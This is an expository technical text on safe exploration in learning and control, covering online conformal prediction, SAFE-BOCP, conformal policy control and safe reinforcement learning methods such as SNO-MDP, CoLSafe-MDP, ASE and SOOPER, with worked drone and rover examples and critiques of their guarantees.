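Recalibrating an ensemble on held-out readings is a simple case of conformal prediction, which sets error margins from a model's past errors. The method works with any model and doesn't assume that the true function is smooth, linear or from a known class. A poor model only makes the margins wider.

### Ordinary conformal prediction

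For the drone, the error that matters is how far the model overestimates clearance. Suppose the engineer holds back 99 flights from training and calculates the overestimate for each. For an error rate of 10%, the margin is the 90th smallest overestimate, and the lower limit on clearance for the next flight is the predicted clearance minus this margin.

As in recalibration, the guarantee comes from counting ranks. It requires all 100 flights to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The next overestimate then has a 10% chance of being among the ten largest, and so above the margin. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this guarantee marginal, because the probability is averaged over both the data set and the next input. The error rate at a particular gain can be much higher.

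A learner that chooses its own trials breaks exchangeability, because each new input depends on earlier readings. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) calls this feedback covariate shift. For example, suppose 100 untried gains are all just below the safety threshold, and each lower limit is too high with probability 10%. About ten of the limits will then be above the threshold. The learner would certify only those ten gains, all of which are unsafe, so the error rate among certified gains would be 100% even though it is 10% across all the gains.

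### Adjusting the margin after each error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed the need for exchangeability by correcting the margin as data arrive. Let $c_t$ be the fraction of past errors that the margin must cover in round $t$. After each outcome, the forecaster updates it by

$$c_{t+1} = c_t + \eta\,(\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\eta$ is a step size, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the predicted range and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, an error raises $c_t$ by 0.09 and a correct prediction lowers it by 0.01. One error and nine correct predictions cancel out, so the margin is steady at one error in ten. If errors are more frequent, the margin widens.

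Adding up the updates over $T$ rounds gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t = \alpha + \frac{c_{T+1}-c_1}{\eta T}.$$

If $c_t$ stays bounded, the last term shrinks to zero and the error rate approaches $\alpha$. Two conventions keep it bounded. When $c_t$ reaches 1, the margin is infinite, so an error is impossible and $c_t$ falls. When $c_t$ drops below 0, the predicted range is empty, so an error is certain and $c_t$ rises. In the example, this keeps $c_t$ between −0.01 and 1.09. If it starts at 0.9, the error rate after 1,000 rounds must be between 9.1% and 10.2%.

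This argument involves no probability, so it holds even if an adversary picks the data. But it requires that the forecaster be able to predict an infinite range, which always contains the true value. Similarly, a safe learner can go back to the safe seed.

### SAFE-BOCP

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, combined this update with SafeOpt. Their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, certifies an input if it belongs to the seed or if $\mu_t(x) - \beta_t\sigma_t(x) \ge h$. The multiplier $\beta_t$ depends on the record of violations instead of a norm bound:

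$$\beta_t = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+c_t}{2}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and the formula treats values of $c_t$ below 0 as 0 and values above 1 as 1. The multiplier is 0 at $c_t = 0$, 1.64 at 0.9 and 2.58 at 0.99. When $c_t$ is 1 or more, the multiplier is infinite and only the seed remains certified.

The deterministic version assumes noise-free readings of the constraint. It guarantees that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the $T$ trials are unsafe. To meet the target by round $T$ and not only in the limit, the update uses a stricter rate in place of $\alpha$:

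$$\alpha' = \frac{T\alpha - 1 - (1-c_1)/\eta}{T-1}.$$

This works because just before the last violation in the run, $c_t$ was below 1, since otherwise the learner would have been in the seed. By the update rule, there were then fewer than $(1-c_1)/\eta + \alpha'(T-1)$ earlier violations. Including the last one, the total is at most $T\alpha$.

Zhang and colleagues state the theorem for every $\alpha$ above zero, but their argument only works if $\alpha'$ is nonnegative, which means $T\alpha$ must be at least $1 + (1-c_1)/\eta$. Some such restriction is unavoidable. For example, a 1% violation rate over 20 flights allows no violations, and without assumptions about $g$, any trial outside the seed could be a violation.

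Short runs allow little exploration even when the condition holds. In a run of 20 trials with $\alpha = 0.1$, $\eta = 2$ and $c_1 = 0$, the multiplier starts at zero, so the learner's first choice has no safety margin. A violation raises $c_t$ by about 1.95, and each safe trial lowers it by 0.05. After one violation, the learner would therefore spend the rest of the run in the seed, although the target allows two violations.

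### Noisy readings

With noise, an unsafe trial can give a reading above the threshold. The probabilistic version of SAFE-BOCP therefore counts a trial as a violation unless its reading clears $h$ by an extra margin $\omega$. The margin is large enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, noise doesn't hide any violation during the whole run. The guarantee becomes

$$\Pr(\text{violation rate over } T \text{ trials} \le \alpha) \ge 1-\delta.$$

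For 25 trials, $\delta = 0.1$ and normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, $\omega$ is about 0.26 m. If the seed clears the threshold by only 0.2 m, about 73% of the readings there count as violations. Then $c_t$ keeps rising during trials in the seed, and the learner never leaves it. The published proof doesn't account for these false alarms, because it assumes that a return to the seed always gives an error signal of zero. The guarantee still holds, because false alarms only make the learner more cautious and don't affect the argument about the last violation.

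This version also needs an upper bound on the probability of large noise values. Zhang and colleagues show how to estimate one from independent noise samples, but the estimate has to be very accurate. In the same example, the chance that noise hides a violation must be at most 0.42% per trial. Their formula requires about 85,000 samples to establish such a bound with 95% confidence. An engineer might collect that many from a sensor on a test bench, but not from test flights.

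### What the Gaussian process still does

The Gaussian process supplies $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$, which determine which inputs the learner certifies at a given multiplier and which of those it tries. Neither proof assumes that the Gaussian process is accurate, so an ensemble or any other model that gives a prediction and a spread could replace it and keep the same guarantee. With a bad model, the learner makes more mistakes and then has to choose more of its trials from the seed.

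In the main simulations, Zhang and colleagues used a constraint function of one variable and averaged the results over 1,000 random reward functions. In the misspecified case, the kernel's length scale was three times too long. The table shows the results without noise. Optimality is the reward of the recommended input as a percentage of the best safe reward.

| Test | Algorithm | Violation rate | Optimality |
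|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trials, correct kernel and a sufficient norm bound | SafeOpt | 0% | About 83% |
| | SAFE-BOCP, target 10% | Below 10% | 84.5% |
| 20 trials, wrong kernel | SafeOpt | Above 10% | Higher than SAFE-BOCP's |
| | SAFE-BOCP, target 10% | Below 10% | About 87.5% |
| 50 trials, wrong kernel | SafeOpt | Above 30% for much of the run | 94.5% by trial 25 |
| | SAFE-BOCP, target 30% | Below 30% | 97.5% by trial 20 |

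When its assumptions held, SafeOpt came within 1.5 percentage points of SAFE-BOCP's reward with no safety violations. With the wrong kernel, SafeOpt lost its guarantee and often violated the safety limit, while SAFE-BOCP stayed within its target violation rate. The case for using SAFE-BOCP therefore depends on whether the engineer doubts the kernel or the norm bound.

In tests with noisy readings and the wrong kernel, SafeOpt met its safety target only when the noise was strong, because this widens its band. SAFE-BOCP met its target at every noise level. Results were similar in a simulated chemical reactor, where the algorithms tuned temperature and acidity over 50 trials. In a third test, the algorithms recommended 100 films to each of ten users, and a rating below 4 out of 5 counted as unsafe. SafeOpt, which aims for no violations, recommended some unsafe films, while SAFE-BOCP stayed within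 the chosen violation rates.

### What an average rate permits

The guarantee allows violations to cluster. With a target rate of 10% and a step size of 0.1, 900 safe trials lower $c_t$ by 9. The learner can then violate the constraint 100 times in a row before $c_t$ returns to its starting value, and the violation rate after 1,000 trials is exactly 10%. The Gaussian process would usually react to the failures much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

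The engineer can limit runs of violations by keeping $c_t$ from falling below zero. Then $c_t$ reaches 1 after at most 12 violations in a row, and the learner returns to the seed. The bound on the overall violation rate still holds, because this change can only raise $c_t$.

SAFE-BOCP also ignores how severe a violation is, so a flight that misses the required clearance by a centimetre counts the same as one that hits a wall. In *Conformal Decision Theory*, Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) apply the update directly to decisions and replace the error signal with a loss between 0 and 1. Their theorem requires a fallback that brings the average loss below the target within a fixed number of steps, whatever happens. They point out that a forecaster always has such a fallback, but finding one for a robot requires knowledge of the environment.

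Keeping the average loss low does not rule out a disaster. In one simulation, a robot crosses a crowd while the algorithm tries to keep its average distance from the nearest person at two metres or more. A robot could meet this target and still hit someone. The robot did collide with people when the step size was close to zero, because the planner then barely reacted when the robot got too close.

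Averaging also requires the run to continue, because after a crash that destroys the drone, no later safe trials can bring the rate back down. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) gives an extreme example of irreparable errors. If one of two actions has an unboundedly good outcome and the other an unboundedly bad one, a learner with no other information can only guess which is which.

### No proof of convergence

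Zhang and colleagues prove only the bound on violations, not how close the recommended input comes to the best safe one.

A forecaster can meet a target coverage rate without learning from the data. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes one that predicts the widest possible range 90% of the time and the narrowest the rest of the time, which gives roughly 90% coverage. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses a similar forecaster as a baseline and calls its predictions "practically useless".

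A safe learner can do the equivalent by repeating the seed for nine trials and trying a new setting on every tenth. Its violation rate never exceeds 10%, whatever the constraint function is. Unlike the useless forecaster, this learner makes progress. With 1,000 settings and noise-free readings, after 10,000 trials it will have tried every setting and identified the best safe one, even if SafeOpt could never have reached it. Allowing some violations removes the obstacle behind Sridharan and Yoo's impossibility theorem, and convergence over a finite list of settings needs no assumption about $g$.

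But the number of trials is proportional to the number of settings, so this is practical only for short lists. SAFE-BOCP can be much faster if its model is good, but with a bad model it may never find the best setting, because even with a multiplier of zero it skips every setting outside the seed whose predicted value is below $h$.

### Accounting for the learner's own choices

Later work tries to control the risk in each round instead of the average over a run. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends conformal guarantees to learners that choose every input from past data. Its method weights past errors by how likely the learner was to produce the data in each possible order. With 20 past trials and one new one, there are about $5\times10^{19}$ orders, so computing the weights exactly is infeasible even for short runs. The guarantee also fails if the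 learner uses the error margins the method produces to decide how to choose its inputs, as a safe learner would.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, address this second problem. They start with a safe policy $\pi_0$, which chooses actions at random with known probabilities and has an acceptable risk. An optimized policy $\pi_t$ may be better but is untested. The learner uses a compromise between them,

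$$\pi_t^{(b)}(a) \propto \min\big(\pi_t(a),\ b\,\pi_0(a)\big),$$

and uses data from earlier policies to find the largest cap $b$ with an acceptable estimated risk. It starts from the most cautious cap and stops as soon as the estimate exceeds the tolerance.

For example, suppose the safe policy uses a new gain in 1% of flights and the optimized policy uses it in 80%. A cap of 5 gives a policy that uses it in 20%. Of 1,000 flights under the safe policy, ten used the new gain, and each counts 20 times. The method also adds one imaginary failure with the largest weight. If one of the ten flights failed and no others did, the estimated risk is 3.9%. If two of the ten failed, it is 5.9%, and a tolerance of 5% would rule out this cap.

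If losses lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss in each round is at most

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)\,s,$$

where $s$ measures how much the chosen cap would change, in relative terms, if one data point were different. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $s = 0.05$, the bound is 14.5%. The theorem assumes exact weights, while the implementation approximates them by treating all past policies as one mixture.

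This method needs no assumption about the shape of $g$, but the safe policy must already take, at least occasionally, every action that the new policy might take. Like robust regression, it can't expand to settings that no earlier policy would have tried.

The experiments also show that the method suits problems where an infeasible proposal does no harm. In one of them, a language model proposed sequences in a test that imitates biomolecular design. Without risk control, more than 80% of the proposals were soon infeasible. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better final results than no control, probably because the learner wasted fewer evaluations. Such high tolerances would not make sense if infeasible proposals were harmful.

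An expected loss of 5% could also come from a method that picks a perfectly safe policy on 19 out of 20 data sets and a policy that always fails on the other. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, aim to rule this out. They compute an upper bound on the risk of all candidate policies at once and deploy only a policy whose bound is within the tolerance. In each round, the probability of choosing a policy that is too risky is then at most $\delta$, but this guarantee holds only asymptotically, as the number of rounds grows. A safe learner most needs protection in the early rounds, when it has little data. Individual trials can also fail under a policy with acceptable risk.

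*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) extends SAFE-BOCP to cases where safety means doing no worse than a standard treatment. Nobody can observe how a patient on the new treatment would have responded to the standard one, so the method uses ordinary conformal prediction to estimate an upper limit for that response, then lowers the permitted violation rate to allow for errors in this limit. The guarantee is still an average over trials, and it now also requires exchangeable data or correct weights.

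### Where a violation rate is enough

Film recommendation is a good match, because a bad suggestion does the user little harm and the system can make thousands more. But the system has to know which suggestions were bad. Zhang and colleagues removed all unrated films from their test, so every recommendation had a rating. Real users often don't rate a film they disliked, and as *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) notes, errors on unobserved rounds don't appear in the data. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) handles one form of missing feedback by treating each candidate prediction range as an option in a bandit problem. A learner with low regret then reaches the target coverage in the long run.

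A limit on the violation rate also suits laboratory screening, where an unsuitable candidate wastes a sample, and simulations, where a crash wastes only computing time. Whether it suits a clinical trial depends on what counts as a violation. A 1% rate may be tolerable if a violation is a slightly smaller fall in blood pressure, but not if it is a dangerous reaction.

If one collision would destroy a drone, the engineer needs a guarantee that covers every trial. The engineer can combine the two approaches if the drone must also fly smoothly enough for its camera to record usable pictures. A Lipschitz certificate could keep every flight clear of the walls, while SAFE-BOCP, choosing only among the certified gains, could limit how often the flight is too rough for the camera.

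## What changes when the learner steers a moving system?

An engineer tuning a drone's gains can try any certified setting on the next flight, however different from the last. A Mars rover has less freedom because, to test a patch of ground, it has to drive there over other patches that must also be safe, and it has to be able to leave afterwards.

A constrained Markov decision process with finitely many states describes this problem. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ moves the learner to state $f(s,a)$, and every state it enters must satisfy $g(s) \ge h$. The learner looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

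### A safe state can be a trap

Suppose a rover moves among five places in a row. It starts at place 2, the only one it knows to be safe. It can stay where it is or move one place left or right, except that it can't return from place 1 to place 2. Place 1 is at the bottom of a steep slope, which the rover can slide down but not climb.

| Place | Is it safe? | Can the rover get there safely? | Can it return to 2 safely? |
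|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | It starts there | It is already there |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | No |
| 5 | Yes | No, the only way leads through 4 | No |

The only new place worth visiting is 3. Even if a photograph from orbit proved that 5 was safe, the rover couldn't use that knowledge. SafeOpt, by contrast, could test an isolated safe gain setting directly. At 1 the rover would be unharmed but stuck for the rest of its mission. An aircraft in a similar state would be worse off, because it can't stop in mid-air and its only moves might be unsafe.

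Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, turned these two requirements into operations on sets. Let $X$ be the set of states the learner may currently visit, and let $S$ be the set of all states it can certify as safe. Then

$$R_{\text{reach}}(X) = X \cup \{f(s,a) : s \in X,\ a \in A\},$$

$$R_{\text{ret}}(S,X) = X \cup \{s \in S : f(s,a) \in X \text{ for some } a \in A\}.$$

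The first set contains every state the learner can reach from $X$ in at most one move (reachability). The second contains every certified state from which the learner can return to $X$ in one move (returnability). Repeating the second construction adds states with longer return routes. The learner may visit a new state only if it is certified, reachable and returnable.

In the corridor, $X = \{2\}$, and suppose the rover can certify $S = \{1,2,3\}$. All three places are reachable, but only 2 and 3 are returnable, so the rover may visit 3 and must stay out of 1. If a tunnel led from 1 to 3, place 1 would become returnable in two moves. The rover could then slide into 1 before it had ever visited 3, relying on the certificate for 3 to get home.

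These checks require the learner to know $f$. SafeMDP, the algorithm in the 2016 paper, assumes $f$ is known and uses a Gaussian process only for the unknown $g$. It provably explores everything that safe moves can reach, but it doesn't optimize a reward.

### Explore first, then earn

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) added reward maximization to safe exploration. Its algorithm, SNO-MDP, first expands the set of states it may visit, much as SafeMDP does, then stays inside that set and follows the policy with the highest plausible reward. The bound on the length of the exploration phase resembles SafeOpt's but has an extra factor, the number of moves between the two states that are hardest to travel between.

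Full exploration can waste time on regions with little reward, so Wachi and Sui also give a test for stopping early. The test assigns every uncertified but possibly safe state its highest plausible reward and every certified state its lowest. If the best plan under these rewards still stays among the certified states, further exploration isn't worthwhile.

Their confidence lemma appears to contain a slip. It cites Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem but multiplies the standard deviation by the square root of the theorem's multiplier. In the earlier example, this would replace 6.2 with 2.5, which is too small for the theorem to support. Using the full multiplier repairs the safety proof and increases the bound on the length of exploration.

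A car needs more than a list of allowed moves between cells, because it can't stop or turn instantly. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) handles continuous motion with known dynamics. Its method plans a whole trajectory that stays in the certified region and ends in a set where the car can remain safe. The car may measure anywhere on the trajectory where the Gaussian process's band is wider than the target accuracy, so it needn't drive to the most uncertain point. The bound on the number of measurements doesn't depend on how finely the space is divided.

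### Averages in place of the Gaussian process

Murali and colleagues keep the rules for reaching and returning but replace the Gaussian process with the Nadaraya-Watson band, which is built from averages of nearby readings. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, must be given the transitions, a safe seed, the noise scale and a Lipschitz constant $L$ for both the reward and the constraint.

With a finite list of states, the program can also update the averages very quickly. For each state, it stores the sum of the kernel weights, the weighted sum of the readings and the sum of the squared weights. A new reading changes these sums only for states within the bandwidth. In the paper's experiments, the bandwidth extends two cells in each direction, so a reading affects at most 13 cells, however many readings came before. The other steps still take longer on larger maps because the program must recompute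 the return routes and plan over all the certified states.

As in CoLSafe, the user chooses a target half-width $\bar e$ for the band, larger than $L$ times the bandwidth $b$. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. Murali and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner never enters an unsafe state and, after exploration, follows a policy whose total discounted reward is within

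$$\frac{2\bar e}{1-\gamma}$$

of the best safe policy's. Exploration takes at most $D\,|\mathcal S|\,N$ moves, where $D$ is the longest trip between two certified states, $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, and $N$ is the number of nearby readings that brings the half-width down to $\bar e$.

The grid-world experiment used 400 cells, with $L = 0.08$, $b = 1$, a noise scale of 0.04, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. For $\bar e = 0.1$, the formula gives $N = 97$. With trips of up to 38 moves, exploration could take almost 1.5 million moves, although the paper's timings cover only 50 to 300 iterations. At this setting, the theorem would allow a loss of 20 in total reward, compared with the 100 that a policy earning 1 at every step would collect.

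The proof of near-optimality compares the learner only with policies that stay inside its final certified set. Unlike Wachi and Sui's theorem, it doesn't show that this set contains everything safe exploration could have certified. To close this gap, the learner would only need to check, before it stops exploring, that its latest readings don't certify any new state.

### Grid worlds and Martian terrain

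In the grid world, CoLSafe-MDP and SNO-MDP found policies with similar rewards, and neither entered an unsafe cell. CoLSafe-MDP needed more iterations to expand its safe set, but each iteration was so much faster that CoLSafe-MDP found safe cells sooner in real time. Its computing time hardly rose between 50 and 300 iterations, while SNO-MDP's grew with the cube of the number of readings.

The second experiment used a 40 × 40 grid of real terrain around a Martian crater. A cell was safe if its slope was at most 29 degrees, and about a sixth of the cells were unsafe.

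| Result on Martian terrain | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP with early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration time | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Time in the reward phase | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Mean reward in the reward phase | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Reported number of certified states | 1,979 | 674 |

The last row can't be a count of cells, because the grid has only 1,600. The program may have counted pairs of a cell and an action, but the claim that CoLSafe-MDP certified nearly three times as many states is uncertain until someone checks what it counted.

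SNO-MDP's violation is weak evidence against Gaussian processes because Murali and colleagues ran it with a constant $\beta_t = 4.1$. If they used Wachi and Sui's formula for the band, the multiplier was the square root of 4.1, or about 2, which is the rule of thumb that failed in Fiedler and colleagues' tests. SNO-MDP was also allowed to stop exploring early, which would make its safe set smaller.

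CoLSafe-MDP's lack of safety violations depended on $L$, which Murali and colleagues carried over from the artificial grid. Near the 29-degree limit, $L = 0.08$ means that the slope changes by at most about 3.5 degrees per unit of distance. A rover that has just landed can't check whether that is true, because it doesn't have the full terrain map.

### Practising on a similar task

Sometimes the danger lies in the transitions between states. A tightrope walker who loses balance hasn't yet been hurt, but may no longer have a safe move. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) considers a learner that knows which actions are immediately dangerous but not where its other actions lead. The outcome of each action is also partly random.

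Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE) lets the walker practise on a rope close to the ground. It relies on a table of analogies supplied by the engineer rather than on the assumption of a smooth function. The table matches the possible outcomes of one action with those of another. For each pair of actions, it also gives an upper limit $\Delta$ on how much the outcome probabilities differ, added up over all outcomes. If the two ropes behave identically, $\Delta = 0$, and every step on the practice rope is as informative as a step on the real one.

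The learner must rule out every fatal outcome before it takes an action, so it also needs to know a number $\tau$ such that every possible outcome has probability at least $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.1$, the learner can rule out an outcome that hasn't appeared in 88 trials, with an error probability of at most 0.0001. With $\tau = 0.01$, this takes 917 trials. Without such a $\tau$, no number of successful crossings would rule out a very rare fall.

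ASE requires a safe seed in which the learner can move freely. To guarantee progress, Roderick and colleagues also assume that whenever a safe action lies at the edge of the known region, every step of some return route has an analogue inside the region with $\Delta \le \tau/4$. Any outcome with probability at least $\tau$ at a step of the return route then has probability at least $3\tau/4$ at its analogue, so practicing the analogue will eventually reveal it.

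Under these assumptions, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. The number of steps on which its policy is worse than the best safe one by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem. For 400 states, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.99, that polynomial allows about $10^{14}$ trials of every action in every state, ignoring constants. Roderick and colleagues say they didn't aim for a tight bound.

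In simulations, ASE never reached a dangerous state. Three algorithms without a safety rule reached, on average, between 85 and 5,016 dangerous states in a grid of islands and between 83 and 768 in a platform game. The table of analogies was correct in these tests because the researchers also wrote the simulated worlds. If the real rope sways more than the practice rope and the table doesn't allow for this, the certificate is false.

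### A safe action in every state

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) extended the safe linear bandit to moving systems. A known list of $d$ features describes each combination of state and action. The cost, reward and transition probabilities are all linear in these features, with unknown coefficients. At every step, the cost of the chosen action must stay below a limit.

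They assume that the learner knows one safe action in every state, along with its cost. This removes traps, because the learner can continue safely from wherever it ends up. The safety proof therefore uses only the linear cost and the known safe actions. The learner could be completely wrong about where its actions lead and still never exceed the limit. The assumption fails in the corridor, where place 4 is unsafe whatever the rover does.

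As in the bandit problem, the features available in each state must form a star-convex set around the safe action. The algorithm, SLUCB-QVI, also exaggerates its uncertainty about the reward, as the bandit algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues does. For episodes of $H$ steps and a safe action that clears the limit by a margin $m$, the factor is

$$\kappa = 1 + \frac{2H}{m},$$

or 201 for ten steps and a margin of 0.1. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, every action is safe and the regret over $T$ steps is of order $\kappa\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$, up to logarithmic factors.

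Amani and colleagues' simulation had five features and ran for 10,000 episodes of three steps each, with no safety violations. The regret bound is useless at that size because it is more than 70 times the highest possible regret, even with the largest possible margin and the theorem's unspecified constant set to 1. They also treated the multiplier of the confidence band as a tuning parameter in their implementation, so the safety theorem doesn't strictly cover the simulation either.

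### Handing control to a fallback policy

A known safe action in every state is a simple kind of fallback. SOOPER, the algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, instead uses a complete fallback policy, which an engineer might obtain from a simulator or old data. This policy is cautious and earns little reward. SOOPER handles continuous states and unknown dynamics, and its safety constraint is that the expected discounted cost of an episode must stay within a budget $\bar c$.

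At each step, the exploring policy proposes an action $a_t$. SOOPER carries it out only if

$$\sum_{i<t}\gamma^i c_i + \gamma^t\,\bar Q(s_t,a_t) < \bar c.$$

The sum is the cost incurred so far. $\bar Q(s_t,a_t)$ is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the learner takes this action once and then lets the fallback control the system. Like ActSafe, the algorithm adds a penalty for model uncertainty at each predicted step. Suppose the budget is 10 and the episode has cost 4 so far. The learner may act if the estimated remaining cost, after discounting, is 5, but the fallback takes over if it is 7.

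The exploring policy trains inside the learned model. A simulated episode ends as soon as the fallback would take control, and the policy receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback would have earned. It therefore learns to avoid handing over control when it can do better itself. It also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, so SOOPER doesn't need a separate exploration phase like ActSafe's.

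Wendl and colleagues assume a well-calibrated model, a known bound on the RKHS norm of the dynamics, and known Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, reward and cost. The fallback must meet the budget under all dynamics that are plausible at the start. From every state, it must also incur no more cost than the best safe policy would. Without this second condition, the rule could block a good policy forever. If an expert driver could take a bend safely at high speed but the fallback couldn't, the estimated cost of handing over to the fallback in the bend would stay high even with a perfect model.

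### What the SOOPER theorems cover

According to the safety theorem, the expected cost of every episode stays within the budget with probability at least $1-\delta$. When the motion is noisy, the published rule doesn't seem strong enough to ensure this. Suppose a crash costs 1, the budget is 0.1, the fallback never crashes, and a shortcut has a 9% risk of a crash each time. Until a crash happens, the cost so far is zero, so the rule allows the shortcut at every step. After ten shortcuts, the probability of a crash is 61%.

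The rule deducts only costs that have occurred, so it does not count risks that the learner took without crashing. Deducting the expected extra cost of every departure from the fallback, whether or not a crash follows, would fix this. In the example, the learner could then take the shortcut only once per episode. Without noise, the problem disappears because the predicted cost equals the cost that occurs.

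The second theorem limits the regret over $N$ episodes to the order of

$$\Gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\,\sqrt N,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the information gain. ActSafe's theorem concerns only the policy it returns after exploring, whereas this bound includes the reward lost while learning. But the power of 7/2 is costly. For a squared exponential kernel and six state and action variables in total, the bound is smaller than $N$ only after about $10^{119}$ episodes, ignoring constants.

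SOOPER's implementation uses an ensemble of neural networks, which nobody has proved to be calibrated. In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the fallback under slightly wrong dynamics, then let SOOPER learn under the correct ones. It was the only method tested that stayed within the safety limit in all five, and it earned at least as much reward as any competitor that did so. It also met the limit in a task with camera images and in one where the fallback came from two million recorded steps.

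SOOPER drove a real remote-controlled race car to a goal behind three tyres, making 60 decisions per second. In five repetitions, the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout learning, and the final policy's reward was about twice the fallback's.

### How much does the model still have to do?

A learner that always uses the fallback policy is safe without any model, provided the fallback is safe, but it never improves. The engineer needs a model to decide how long the learner can wait before handing control to the fallback. This requires predicting what the fallback would do from the next state, which is much easier than predicting what every policy would do. The engineer can also check many of these predictions safely by running the fallback and comparing the results.

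A model error in this task can still cause a crash. Suppose the car travels at 3 m/s and the fallback brakes at 3 m/s², so it needs 1.5 m to stop. If the model predicts braking at 5 m/s², SOOPER may wait until the tyre is 0.9 m away before handing over to the fallback. The car then hits the tyre at 1.9 m/s, even with the fallback braking at its full 3 m/s². If the model underestimated the braking instead, SOOPER would only hand over too early and lose some reward.

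Starting from a safe policy isn't enough. All the methods in the simulations started from the same fallback policy, including two standard ones that just continued to train it, but only SOOPER met the limit in every task. The rule for handing over control therefore mattered. That rule depends on the model, so the ensemble must have been accurate enough near the states where control switched.

Returnability checks serve the same purpose as a fallback policy. When the rover confirms that it can get from place 3 back to place 2, it has found a short fallback policy for place 3. SNO-MDP and CoLSafe-MDP compute such a route for every new state, so they require known transitions. In SOOPER, an engineer supplies the fallback policy in advance, so the dynamics can be unknown.

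### Safe steps and safe averages

SNO-MDP, CoLSafe-MDP, ASE and SLUCB-QVI all guarantee that, with high probability, every step of the run is safe. SOOPER and ActSafe limit the expected cost of an episode, so a budget of 0.1 collisions per episode permits about ten collisions in 100 episodes. Amani and colleagues also give a randomized version of SLUCB-QVI with an intermediate guarantee, which limits the expected cost of each step. This version doesn't need star-convexity because the learner may mix actions.

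Discounting weakens SOOPER's limit further. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 300 counts as only 0.05, so a policy certain to collide at that step would use half of a budget of 0.1. The experiments avoid this problem by reporting undiscounted costs, but the theorem applies to discounted costs.

A budget of zero makes ActSafe's guarantee strict, but it doesn't work with SOOPER. SOOPER's rule requires the predicted total cost to be strictly below the budget. Costs are never negative, so with a budget of zero the fallback would always be in control.

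SOOPER also assumes that someone returns the system to a starting position after each episode. Nobody can lift a Mars rover out of a dead end the way a person can lift a toy car, so the rover needs returnability or an equivalent. Wendl and colleagues name learning without resets and enforcing limits on individual states as open problems.
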